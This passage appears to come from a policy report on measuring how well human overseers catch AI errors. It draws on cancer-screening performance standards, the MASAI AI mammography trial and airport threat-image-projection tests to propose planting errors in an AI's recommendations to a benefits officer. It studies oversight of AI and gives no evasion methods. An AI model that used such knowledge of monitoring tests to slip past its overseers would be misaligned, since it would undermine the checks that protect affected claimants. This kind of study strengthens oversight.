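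An AI overseer resembles the self-test most closely. The benefits officer does the job of a diagnostic test when deciding whether a recommendation is wrong. Paired limits on misses and false alarms are feasible because the officer sorts many similar cases into two groups and someone can usually establish the right answer. But the officer also uses a screen and an override button. If the officer spots an error but overturns the wrong claim because two buttons look alike, a usability test with 15 people would be a cheap way to find the fault. A provider could reasonably run that test first, since there is little point in measuring the miss rate of an interface it is about to redesign.

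Officers still aren't interchangeable in the way that HIV tests are. If ten officers each caught all 40 of their planted errors, the office could claim a perfect score on 400, the same number as for HIV-1, and an average miss rate below 0.75 per cent for those ten. But each officer's own result would show only that their miss rate was below about 7 per cent.

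## Cancer screening: targets for people who read mammograms and smears

Screening programmes employ people to search thousands of images, nearly all of them normal, for the few that need action. Unlike pilots, or nurses who use infusion pumps, these people work to numerical targets. England limits how many cancers may appear after a clear mammogram, and in the United States everyone who reads cervical smears must score at least 90 per cent in a yearly test.

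### How programmes find missed cancers

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. The reader, usually a radiologist, either recalls the woman for further tests or clears her until the next round. Those tests soon show whether the recall was justified, but cleared women don't get them, so a missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or a later mammogram shows it. The benefits office has the same problem with the recommendations its officer approves.

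Programmes therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. BreastCheck, the Irish programme, counts invasive cancers for two years after a negative result. England counts them for three, because it invites women every three years. Services can use these counts to calculate the programme's sensitivity and specificity, according to the English guidance *Breast screening reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers*.

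Some interval cancers aren't a reader's mistake, because the tumour was too small to see at the time of the screen or started to grow afterwards. BreastCheck counts an interval cancer as a false negative only if a blind review of the earlier mammogram finds an abnormality where the cancer later appeared, with signs that would normally justify a recall. The review has to be blind because a faint shadow looks much more suspicious to someone who knows it became cancer.

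A benefits office could count successful appeals in a similar way. It would need to leave out appeals that succeeded on new evidence, and have someone re-examine each file without knowing how the appeal ended. Even then it would probably miss many errors, because a claimant who receives too little money may never find out, whereas most people with a growing tumour eventually see a doctor.

Test sets with known answers give faster results. The study *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* used a set of 110 examinations that an American research consortium had developed to evaluate radiologists. It contained 15 confirmed cancers, 14 harmless cases that three experts would still have recalled, and 81 that they would have cleared. The experts rated three of the cancers as obvious, seven as intermediate and five as subtle. In ordinary practice, radiologists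 had recalled all the obvious cancers, six of the intermediate and four of the subtle. Grading the cases shows what kind of cancer a reader misses, which a single score would not show. But 15 cancers, like the 15 users in a device test, are too few to measure a miss rate precisely.

### Targets for a whole service

England's *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* apply to local screening services, not to individual readers. They include these:

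| Measure | Acceptable | Achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, first screen | Below 9% | Below 7% |
| Women recalled, later screens | Below 4% | Below 3% |
| Recalled women who have cancer, first screen | At least 8% | At least 12% |
| Recalled women who have cancer, later screens | At least 24% | At least 33% |
| Invasive cancers found, divided by the number expected | At least 1.0 | At least 1.2 |
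| Invasive interval cancers in the first year | Below 0.65 per 1,000 women | Not set |
| In the second year | Below 1.40 per 1,000 | Not set |
| In the third year | Below 1.65 per 1,000 | Not set |

The two levels give a service a target beyond the minimum. The Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme's *BSP Annual Report 2023-24* (2026) marks each result green if it reaches the achievable level, amber if it reaches only the acceptable level, and red if it reaches neither.

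The limits on interval cancers aren't miss rates, because the denominator is all the women screened and not the women who had cancer. To convert them, suppose that a service recalls 4 per cent of women at later screens and that 24 per cent of those have cancer. It finds 9.6 cancers per 1,000 women. In Northern Ireland, 83 per cent of the cancers that screening found were invasive, and at that share the service would find about 8 invasive cancers per 1,000. If its interval cancers were exactly at the English limits, its miss rate would be

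0.65 ÷ (8 + 0.65), or 7.5 per cent, counting the first year only

2.05 ÷ (8 + 2.05), or 20 per cent, counting two years

3.70 ÷ (8 + 3.70), or 32 per cent, counting all three

The same readers and mammograms can produce different miss rates, depending on how long after the reading misses are counted. A legal limit on misses therefore has to specify that period, or the body that measures compliance can choose one that makes the miss rate look low.

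England derived its targets in two different ways. The expected number of cancers comes from a Swedish trial in two counties, which had shown fewer deaths from breast cancer after seven years of follow-up, according to *Age standardised detection ratios*. Officials adjust the figure for the ages of the women screened, and have raised it by 20 per cent because breast cancer has become more common. A service that meets the target finds about as many cancers as a programme known to have saved lives.

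The recall limits are based on what English services were already doing. *Breast screening supporting information* explains that officials used the interquartile range, the middle half of services, in data from 2016 to 2019, and cut the limit for later screens from 7 to 4 per cent. The limit is realistic because most services already meet it, but it isn't based on how much harm a recall or a missed cancer does. If services respond by recalling fewer women, the next revision could be stricter, and fewer recalls may mean more missed cancers. RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* reports that a study of the British programme found this pattern. One of the researchers, Elizabeth Burnside, suggested that programmes may need a minimum recall rate as well.

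England isn't unusual in relying on judgement and past performance. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, found 20 quality measures for mammography in 11 guidelines. All 11 included the recall rate, and seven included interval cancers. Only five of the 20 had support beyond expert opinion in any guideline.

Interval cancers are also few and slow to count. According to the English standards, a service's figures are likely to be meaningful only with at least three years of data. If a service screens 14,000 women a year and its true rate is exactly the first-year limit, it would expect nine interval cancers in the first year after screening, but could easily see anywhere from four to 15. By the time it has three years of screens and has followed each woman for three more, the oldest mammograms are six years old, some of the readers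 may have left, and an AI system might have been updated a dozen times.

English services deal with the delay by also tracking measures that are available sooner. They get provisional recall rates every quarter and, once a year, the share of recalled women who have cancer. These can show that something has changed, but they can't replace the count of interval cancers.

*Introduction of organised mammography screening in tyrol* compares the results of an Austrian pilot with older European targets, which express interval cancers as a share of the cancers expected without screening. In the first year after a screen, the share should be no more than 30 per cent. If two women in 1,000 would develop breast cancer each year without screening, that allows 0.6 interval cancers per 1,000, close to the English limit. Because the target is a share, it allows more interval cancers in places where cancer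 is more common. The Tyrol pilot reported 9 per cent, well within the target, but this was based on two interval cancers among about 10,500 women, and the true figure could have been as high as 33 per cent.

In October 2025 the European Union released a voluntary certification scheme for breast cancer services (European Commission Joint Research Centre, *The official European QA scheme for Breast Cancer Services*, 2025). Under the European Commission's manual for the scheme, a service must review its indicators every year and record what it will do about any that fall short, so a missed target leads first to an improvement plan rather than a penalty.

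### A minimum standard for one radiologist

A service can meet its targets while one of its readers misses far more than the others. In *Identifying Minimally Acceptable Interpretive Performance Criteria for Screening Mammography* (2010), Carney and colleagues tried to define the lowest acceptable performance for an individual radiologist in the United States. They used the Angoff method, which examiners often use to set pass marks. Judges estimate how a barely competent candidate would perform, compare their estimates and revise them.

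Ten expert radiologists imagined a pool of 100 doctors who read mammograms and decided where acceptable performance ended. After each round they saw a summary of everyone's answers. They then saw data on how American radiologists actually performed, and how many would fall outside the proposed limits, and revised their answers until they agreed. A radiologist outside the limits would be considered for further training, not banned from reading. The main limits were:

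| Measure | Considered for further training if |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% |
| Specificity | Below 88% or above 95% |
| Recall rate | Below 5% or above 12% |
| Cancers found | Below 2.5 per 1,000 mammograms |

Between 18 and 28 per cent of radiologists would have fallen below the minimums for sensitivity or the number of cancers found. Between 34 and 49 per cent would have failed to meet the limits on false alarms, which included some on the share of recalled women who had cancer. If training brought everyone into the acceptable range, the researchers expected screening to detect 14 more cancers and produce 880 fewer false alarms per 100,000 women. Fourteen is a small gain, since screening usually finds several hundred cancers in that many women, and most of the expected benefit was in sparing healthy women further tests.

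Showing the experts real data made their limits more practical, because a standard that sent nine radiologists in ten for retraining would have been useless. It also tied the limits partly to how well radiologists already performed. If American radiologists had performed worse, the experts might have set looser limits, although a missed cancer would have done the same harm. An AI regulator that convened a panel of experienced benefits officers would also have to decide whether to show them data. It could ask the panel to set limits before and after seeing the data, publish both sets and explain the difference.

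The limits also don't transfer well between countries. A radiologist who recalls 3.5 per cent of women at later screens is within the English limit but below the American minimum. The two countries screen at different intervals, and English services normally have two people read each mammogram.

Diana Miglioretti, who worked on the 2010 study, later led an update that judged the measures in combination, so that a radiologist who found many cancers could recall more women. A single radiologist also sees very few cancers. Miglioretti told AuntMinnie, in *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*, that the American minimum is 480 mammograms a year. At five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a radiologist who read the minimum would see only about two cancers a year.

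That radiologist would take four years to see ten cancers, and ten are too few to apply the 75 per cent limit fairly. A reader with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent would find seven or fewer, and fail, about a third of the time, while one whose true sensitivity was only 65 per cent would find at least eight, and pass, about a quarter of the time.

*Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* proposes a way to handle this uncertainty. It uses a benchmark of 2.4 cancers found per 1,000 mammograms, which 90 per cent of the American physicians in its reference data exceed. A physician counts as adequate only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval around their own result is above that benchmark. A typical physician, who finds 4.4 per 1,000, would need to read roughly 3,000 mammograms to count as adequate, which takes more than six years at 480 a year.

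The opposite rule would presume that readers are adequate until the interval is entirely below the benchmark. That would protect good readers but leave poor ones at work for years. The choice between the two rules matters more than a few percentage points on the limit, and lawmakers would have to make it in any law that includes a miss rate.

Requiring readers to see more cases shortens the wait. The European scheme expects a breast radiologist to have read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms in the previous year. At five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, even the lower figure gives about 17 cancers a year.

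### AI-supported reading and the number of extra misses to allow

A Swedish trial called MASAI used a different kind of limit, comparing misses under a new way of reading mammograms with misses under the old one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

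If a tenth of mammograms scored 10, this arrangement would need 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 45 per cent. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports an actual reduction of 44 per cent. Screening also detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group.

Those results came early. The researchers then had to wait to see how many cancers appeared in women whom the radiologists had cleared. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the answer:

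| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference is only 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to about 18 per cent more. The trial therefore didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to establish that AI-supported reading isn't much worse.

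This kind of trial is called a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest increase in bad outcomes they would accept in return for the new method's advantages. The new method passes if the confidence interval excludes any larger increase. Here, the margin is a tolerable difference in misses. The MASAI results pass with a margin of 20 per cent, because the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18 per cent increase, but they would fail with a margin of 10 per cent, even though the AI group had fewer interval cancers. At the standard group's rate, a 20 per cent margin means accepting up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for 44 per cent less reading.

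A stricter margin requires a much larger trial. If AI made no difference, ruling out a 10 per cent increase would take around 1,700 interval cancers, and therefore at least a million women.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The researchers assigned women at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 known cancers and the standard group only 355. Some of the extra cancers that AI helped to find would presumably have appeared at the next screen. Others might never have caused symptoms, a problem known as overdiagnosis. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, so finding harmless ones raises it. Finding them doesn't lower the interval cancer rate, which is a good reason to judge the trial mainly by that rate.

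Measured sensitivity also depends on the follow-up period. In MASAI, two Swedish radiologists reading together had a sensitivity of 73.8 per cent, which is below the American minimum for one radiologist. But MASAI counted cancers that appeared up to two years after a clear mammogram, whereas American researchers usually count them for one year, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Swedish radiologists are worse.

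With a relative limit, an AI regulator wouldn't have to decide how many missed errors are tolerable in total, only how many more than before. A benefits office could compare claims that officers decide with AI advice against claims that officers decide alone. But the limit would be loose if the initial miss rate were high, and the allowance can compound. If three successive versions of a system each caused 20 per cent more misses than the one before, and each passed, misses would end up 73 per cent higher. A regulator could prevent this compounding by comparing every new version with the original arrangement.

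The MASAI trial measured the cancers missed when radiologists and AI worked together. It didn't separately measure how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested that by deliberately showing radiologists wrong suggestions.

### The American rules for cervical smears

To read a cervical smear, a technician searches a glass slide of cells under a microscope for abnormal ones, which may be only a handful among many thousands. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that American laboratories were missing cervical cancers, and that some let technicians rush through far too many slides or paid them by the slide. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year. The rules under that law cover technicians' workload, the checking of their work and their individual skill.

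The workload limit is 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories a person works for. *Interpretive Guidelines §493.1274(d)(2)* (2015) explains that this is an absolute maximum and not a target, because not everyone can read 100 slides accurately. The limit leaves less than five minutes per slide over an eight-hour day. New York State's proposed rules, in the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), would allow at most 80 gynaecological slides, or six minutes each.

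A workload limit is much easier to enforce than a miss rate, because an inspector can check it from the laboratory's records without knowing whether the diagnoses were right. It also addresses excessive workload, a cause of misses that Article 26 of the AI Act leaves largely to the deployer. But it doesn't ensure careful reading, because a technician who has six minutes for a slide may still spend only one.

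Laboratories must also rescreen 10 per cent of the cases that their technicians call negative. One-person laboratories, and those that employ only suitably qualified pathologists, are exempt, although *Interpretive Guidelines §493.1274(c)(1)* requires them to have another programme for detecting errors. Rescreening is mainly useful for measuring the miss rate. If the laboratory chooses the cases at random, rescreening a tenth of the negatives can't catch more than about a tenth of the misses.

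The benefits office could do the same. Its officer approves about 11,400 recommendations a year, 240 of them wrong. If a colleague re-examined a random tenth of these, about 1,140 files, and missed nothing, they would find around 24 errors. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 240 misses. The officer caught another 360 errors, so the estimated miss rate is 240 out of 600, or 40 per cent. With only 24 errors in the sample, the true rate could be from about 30 to 50 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is well above a limit of 10 per cent.

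### A pass mark with ten slides

The third rule is the nearest thing in any of these fields to a legal limit on an individual's errors. Everyone who examines smears must take a test at least once a year, with ten slides and two hours to read them. The current text, in eCFR's *Title 42*, the online edition of the federal rules, sets the consequences:

- Anyone who scores below 90 per cent takes another ten-slide test within 45 days of the laboratory learning of the failure.
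- After a second failure, the person needs remedial training, and the laboratory must have all of their new smears re-examined until they score 90 per cent on a test with 20 slides.
- After a third failure, they must stop reading smears until they have completed 35 hours of further education and passed another 20-slide test.

A laboratory that doesn't enforce these steps can lose its permission to test smears and its Medicare payments for them.

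Ten slides are too few to tell good readers from poor ones. In a simplified version of the test, every slide counts equally and a reader passes with no more than one error. A reader who errs on 20 per cent of slides gets all ten right with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, and makes exactly one error with a probability of 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 27 per cent. That reader passes 38 per cent of the time. The table compares this with a 20-slide test that allows two errors:

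| Reader's true error rate | Passes ten slides | Passes 20 slides |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 92% |
| 10% | 74% | 68% |
| 20% | 38% | 21% |

Doubling the length of the test makes it harder for poor readers and no harder for good ones, but a fifth of poor readers still pass. If the test had 100 slides and allowed ten errors, 99 per cent of good readers would pass and fewer than 1 per cent of poor readers would. At the official pace of 12 minutes per slide, that test would take 20 hours.

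Retests make the scheme better than a single test suggests. A reader with a 5 per cent error rate fails the first test about one year in 12, but fails both the first test and the retest less than once in 100 years. A reader with a 20 per cent error rate has about a 39 per cent chance each year of failing both, and the laboratory must then re-examine that person's work. If that reader didn't improve, the chance of this happening at least once in three years would be 77 per cent. A short test can therefore work as a filter if it is repeated regularly and a failure leads first to a retest, not dismissal. An AI regulator could copy this design at little cost.

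The real scoring is harsher than the simplified version because missing even one high-grade lesion or cancer means automatic failure, according to XIFIN's *Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009). If each test contained two such slides, a reader who misses 5 per cent of them would fail for this reason alone about one year in ten. In 2009 CMS, which administers the rules, proposed testing readers on 20 slides every two years and letting them miss up to two high-grade lesions or cancers and still pass. In August 2026 the rules still required ten slides every year.

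### Artificial tests and defensive readers

People may behave differently when they know they are taking a test. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, a laboratory study, five experienced radiologists read 200 cases. With no limit on recalls, they recalled between 18.5 and 34 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent at a woman's first screen in Australian practice. The researchers suggest this may be because the radiologists knew no real patient would suffer from a recall and expected more cancers than usual. The radiologists also lacked the earlier mammograms and medical histories they normally consult.

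The smear test has similar problems. Its results could overstate a technician's accuracy, because it allows 12 minutes per slide, more than twice the time available at the daily maximum workload, and because a technician who knows that the test contains abnormal slides will look harder for them than in normal work, where they are rare. The results could also understate accuracy, because technicians can normally pass a doubtful slide to a pathologist, and the test doesn't credit them for doing so.

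These are good reasons not to treat a test score as a reader's real miss rate. They matter less when the test is used to compare readers, because everyone faces the same conditions. If the laboratory setting mainly makes readers more willing to recall patients, a test that records both misses and false alarms can still show who is better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Someone who performs poorly with plenty of time and full warning is also unlikely to do better on a busy afternoon.

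Readers may also protect themselves at the patient's expense. In the smear-reading test, a technician who wrongly reports a normal slide as high-grade loses at most the marks for that slide, but one who misses a high-grade lesion fails, so it is safer to report anything doubtful. A radiologist who fears blame for a missed cancer has the same reason to recall more women. Some of this caution is desirable, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary test. But the scoring sets the balance between missed cancers and unnecessary tests, and perhaps nobody has checked whether patients would choose that balance.

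Screening programmes limit defensive recall by capping the recall rate. A cap can encourage readers to recall too few women, so the English guidance also warns that when a very high share of recalled women turn out to have cancer, the service may be recalling only the obvious cases and missing smaller cancers that appear later. Carney and colleagues' panel set a minimum recall rate as well as a maximum.

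An AI regulator could set a similar range for the share of recommendations that an officer overturns. This share would be cheap to monitor every month, and the range would identify officers who approve everything and those who overturn half of the claims to be safe. But it wouldn't show whether an officer had overturned the right claims, so it would only be useful alongside a direct measure of misses.

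## Airport security: testing screeners with planted threats

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP) to test their X-ray screeners during ordinary work. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Screeners can't tell in advance which bags are tests, unlike technicians who read ten test slides a year and know they are being tested. TIP therefore measures each screener's miss rate during live work. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require such a measurement.

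### How threat image projection works

American airports began introducing threat image projection (TIP) in 2000. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the software would record each screener's responses so that officials could judge how well security teams performed. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019.

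Screeners at that airport logged in under their own names and usually examined X-ray images for about 20 minutes at a time. The software chose from a library of about 1,000 threat images, which showed roughly 250 items from four angles each. More than half of the images were of bombs. The software added a threat image to 2.9 per cent of bags, which is within the 1 to 4 per cent that airports generally use.

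A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the picture disappeared and the screener examined the bag again, in case it contained a real threat. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag. Screeners also learn about their misses. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that appears when a screener doesn't respond within a set time.

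The score is the hit rate, the share of planted threats that the screener finds. It leaves out false alarms, so a screener could raise it by rejecting more bags, which would slow the queue. The airport's system counted only the total number of rejected bags, which didn't isolate false alarms because many of those bags contained too much liquid or a laptop in the wrong place. Another kind of TIP shows pre-recorded images of whole bags, so an airport can mix in harmless ones and measure false alarms too. It works only where screeners can't see the actual bags, as is common with checked luggage.

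Screeners who score below a threshold often have to retrain and recertify before returning to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

### How many planted threats a fair score needs

Some planted threats are much easier to spot than others, so luck affects a short test. Buser and colleagues measured this with "reliability", the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. They split each screener's results into two random halves and examined how closely the halves agreed. Reliability grew with the number of tests according to a standard formula. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

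kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

On average, 125 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which the researchers consider enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A reliability of 0.8 required 214 planted threats per screener, and 0.9 required 481. The average screener saw 345 in six months.

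By the end of the four years, screeners needed about twice as many tests for their scores to be as reliable as before, because most scores were high and differed little. The screeners may have become better at the job or just learned to recognise the images. The researchers advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

Making the test harder whenever scores rise is a good way to rank screeners, but it is awkward for a regulator with a fixed limit, because a pass mark of 90 per cent then means something different each year. The regulator would have to grade the difficulty of the images and adjust the pass mark to match.

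### What the law requires, and what is secret

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* sets detailed rules for threat image projection (TIP). The system must not warn the screener of a planted image, must vary the position of the threat, and must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. The national authority must monitor whether the images are realistic and up to date.

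The regulation also required X-ray screeners to spend at least six hours every six months practising and taking tests on image libraries. TIP could replace this training only if its library had at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles, far more than the library in Buser's study. Screeners must pass an image interpretation test before they start work and again at least every three years. If they don't recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months, they can no longer do the job. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) tightened these tests from January 2026. The images must now vary in difficulty and cover every relevant category of prohibited article, and any training institute that runs the test for the authority must be independent of the screeners' employers.

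These published rules don't include the score a screener needs. Buser and colleagues report that the EU prescribes extra training for screeners whose TIP hit rate falls below a threshold. That threshold is presumably in the unpublished decision that the 2015 regulation cites for further details of TIP.

American law doesn't state a detection rate either. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires operational tests and a yearly evaluation of every screener. Screeners who fail an operational test may not perform the function tested again until they have completed remedial training. A single test is a crude measure, since a screener who finds 95 per cent of threats will still fail one test in 20 on average, but retraining is a mild consequence, so the error may not matter much.

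The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, keeps the results of planted-threat tests secret. John Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the TSA was justified in classifying validated test results, any analysis of trends, and specific weaknesses.

Secrecy makes more sense here than in medicine, where no one is trying to evade detection. An attacker who knew that screeners at one airport often missed a certain kind of bomb could choose that airport and that bomb. But secrecy also means that passengers can't find out whether the threshold is 60 or 95 per cent, whether their airport meets it, or whether screeners have improved. Members of Congress can see the results, but at a public hearing, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) could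 discuss them only in general terms and offered a private briefing.

An AI regulator could usually publish more than an airport security regulator. Someone making fraudulent benefit claims would like to know which forged documents the officers overlook, but would gain little from learning that the office missed 12 per cent of planted cases when the limit was 10 per cent. The regulator could publish the limit and the overall result but keep the planted cases and the specific weaknesses secret.

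### Why people miss rare things

Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and this makes a bomb harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

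One explanation for missing rare targets is that people require stronger evidence before reporting one, which signal detection theory describes as raising their threshold. That would be reasonable if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, but at an airport a miss is far worse. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people disengage from the task when they rarely find anything. If so, an employer might do better to shorten shifts than to tell people to be more suspicious.

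Even trained screeners miss more banned objects when those objects are rare. Wolfe's team later showed newly trained airport screeners five sets of X-rays, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they detected a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and that some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. In medicine, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers, more than when they read the same cases in a session where half had cancer.

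People also miss rare kinds of target more often. In data from a mobile game about baggage screening, players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players had less practice with the rarest items, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

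The effect is difficult to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* adds two more remedies, but an employer could not easily give staff false feedback about their results and then use those results to decide who needs retraining.

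TIP resembles the remedy that worked, because it makes threats more common and gives feedback. The evidence on planting targets evenly throughout the work is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets with feedback did reduce misses, but when people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. A screener who sees many planted guns may therefore get better at finding guns but not much better at finding bombs.

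### Covert tests

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real or imitation weapon through the checkpoint. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, an agent set off the metal detector, but the screener's pat-down missed a fake bomb taped to the agent's back. Officials confirmed the figures to CNN, and a spokesperson said the numbers in such reports never look good (CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*).

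The 70 attempts were not a random sample of what passengers carry, and they tested much more than the screeners' eyesight. If they had been a random sample, the true miss rate would be between about 88 and 99 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the 95 per cent figure as a miss rate for baggage screeners looking for rare targets. This is misleading because a bad pat-down has nothing to do with finding a rare object in a picture.

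The secretary of homeland security reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered immediate improvements and a full review of procedures, according to Common Dreams (2015). In September the inspector general completed a classified audit of covert tests at eight airports. Roth's team blamed technology, procedures and human error, and he said it had found "layers of security simply missing" (The Washington Times (2015)). In June the press had described tests at dozens of airports, so it isn't clear whether the audit covered the same tests.

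Roth (2016) told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* that his office had carried out eight covert testing audits since 2004. In earlier testimony, he had said he hoped the TSA's days of "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending. Without the leak, the department might still have acted on the 2015 results, but the public would not have known what it was responding to.

Screeners reportedly failed about 80 per cent of the tests in a further round in 2017 (International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*). Outsiders cannot tell whether this was an improvement without knowing how many attempts there were or how hard they were.

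Screeners at the European airport in Buser's study did much better, finding 79 per cent of the items in 1,184 covert tests. The airport ran these tests itself, and the study included only items hidden in bags. Detection also depended heavily on the difficulty of the test. The study's statistical model implies that screeners at the baseline checkpoint would find about 82 per cent of guns in the easiest tests and 35 per cent in the hardest. A detection rate from covert tests therefore means little without a description of the tests.

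The 79 per cent was lower than the same screeners' TIP hit rate. One reason is that planted images can look artificial. Screeners judged about a third of the images at an international airport to be unrealistic (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Covert tests can also include later steps such as a hand search, so a weapon that the screener spotted on the X-ray can still count as missed if a colleague fails to find it in the bag.

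Still, screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the TIP hit rate. So TIP is useful for comparing screeners or years, but someone who finds 90 per cent of planted threats will probably find fewer than 90 per cent of real ones.

### Planting errors in an AI system's output

The benefits office could plant about 30 wrong recommendations a month among the officer's usual 1,000, close to the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent. Reviewing them would take about 3 per cent of the officer's time. After ten months the office would have the 300 results it needs to test a miss-rate limit of 1 per cent. The airport's reliability figures wouldn't transfer directly, because they depend on how much screeners differ from one another.

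A screener who misses a planted picture of a gun harms nobody, but an officer who misses a planted error in an AI's recommendation could cost a family its rent money. This is why the Spanish agency AESIA confines its forced-error test to test environments. To test officers in live work, an office could plant entire fictional claims, like the pre-recorded images of whole bags used in airport screening. It would have to invent convincing documents and make sure the payment system rejected the claims. It could instead alter the AI's recommendation on a real claim, hold the officer's decision, reveal the alteration and ask for a new decision on the original recommendation. This second method is cheaper, but a single software fault could send a deliberate error to a real claimant. Where an AI's output takes effect at once, as when it steers a vehicle, planted errors should be used only in a simulator.

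The planted errors also have to resemble the errors the AI makes. Reusing the AI's past mistakes would make the test realistic, but the office knows only about the mistakes that somebody caught. A test built only from those would leave out the errors that everyone misses, and so overstate how well the officers detect errors. The office could also re-examine a random sample of approved claims and add the errors it finds.

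Planting errors affects the officer's attention more when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 30 planted errors a month raise the share of wrong recommendations only to about 8 per cent. If it were wrong just 0.5 per cent of the time, the officer would see 35 errors a month instead of five. The officer would probably become more alert, but would also have reason to trust the AI less than it deserved and might overturn more sound recommendations. The measured miss rate would also apply only while the planting continued. An office that planted errors for a month before an inspection and then stopped would be reporting a rate that no longer applied to its claimants' cases.

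Feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. Likewise, an officer who overturns a suspicious recommendation and then learns it wasn't a test might decide it was sound after all. The office could avoid this by waiting until the end of the day to reveal which errors it had planted, but the officer would then learn less from each one.

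Airports are starting to face the same questions about AI. EU Global Threats (2026) describes software that recognises threat objects and suspicious shapes in X-ray images. If the software marks most of the planted threats, a screener can score well just by following the marks. Airports would need to plant some threats that the software overlooks and score those separately.

Buser and colleagues don't think TIP can replace covert tests, and an AI regulator would need an equivalent of both. Auditors could submit fictional applications designed to make the AI go wrong, which would test the AI, the officer and the override button together. These applications would be too few to score each officer, but enough to check the planted-error results. If officers missed 10 per cent of the planted errors and 25 per cent of the errors in the auditors' applications, the regulator should rely on the 25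 per cent figure until somebody could explain the difference.

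## Remote biometric identification: the two-person check in Article 14(5)

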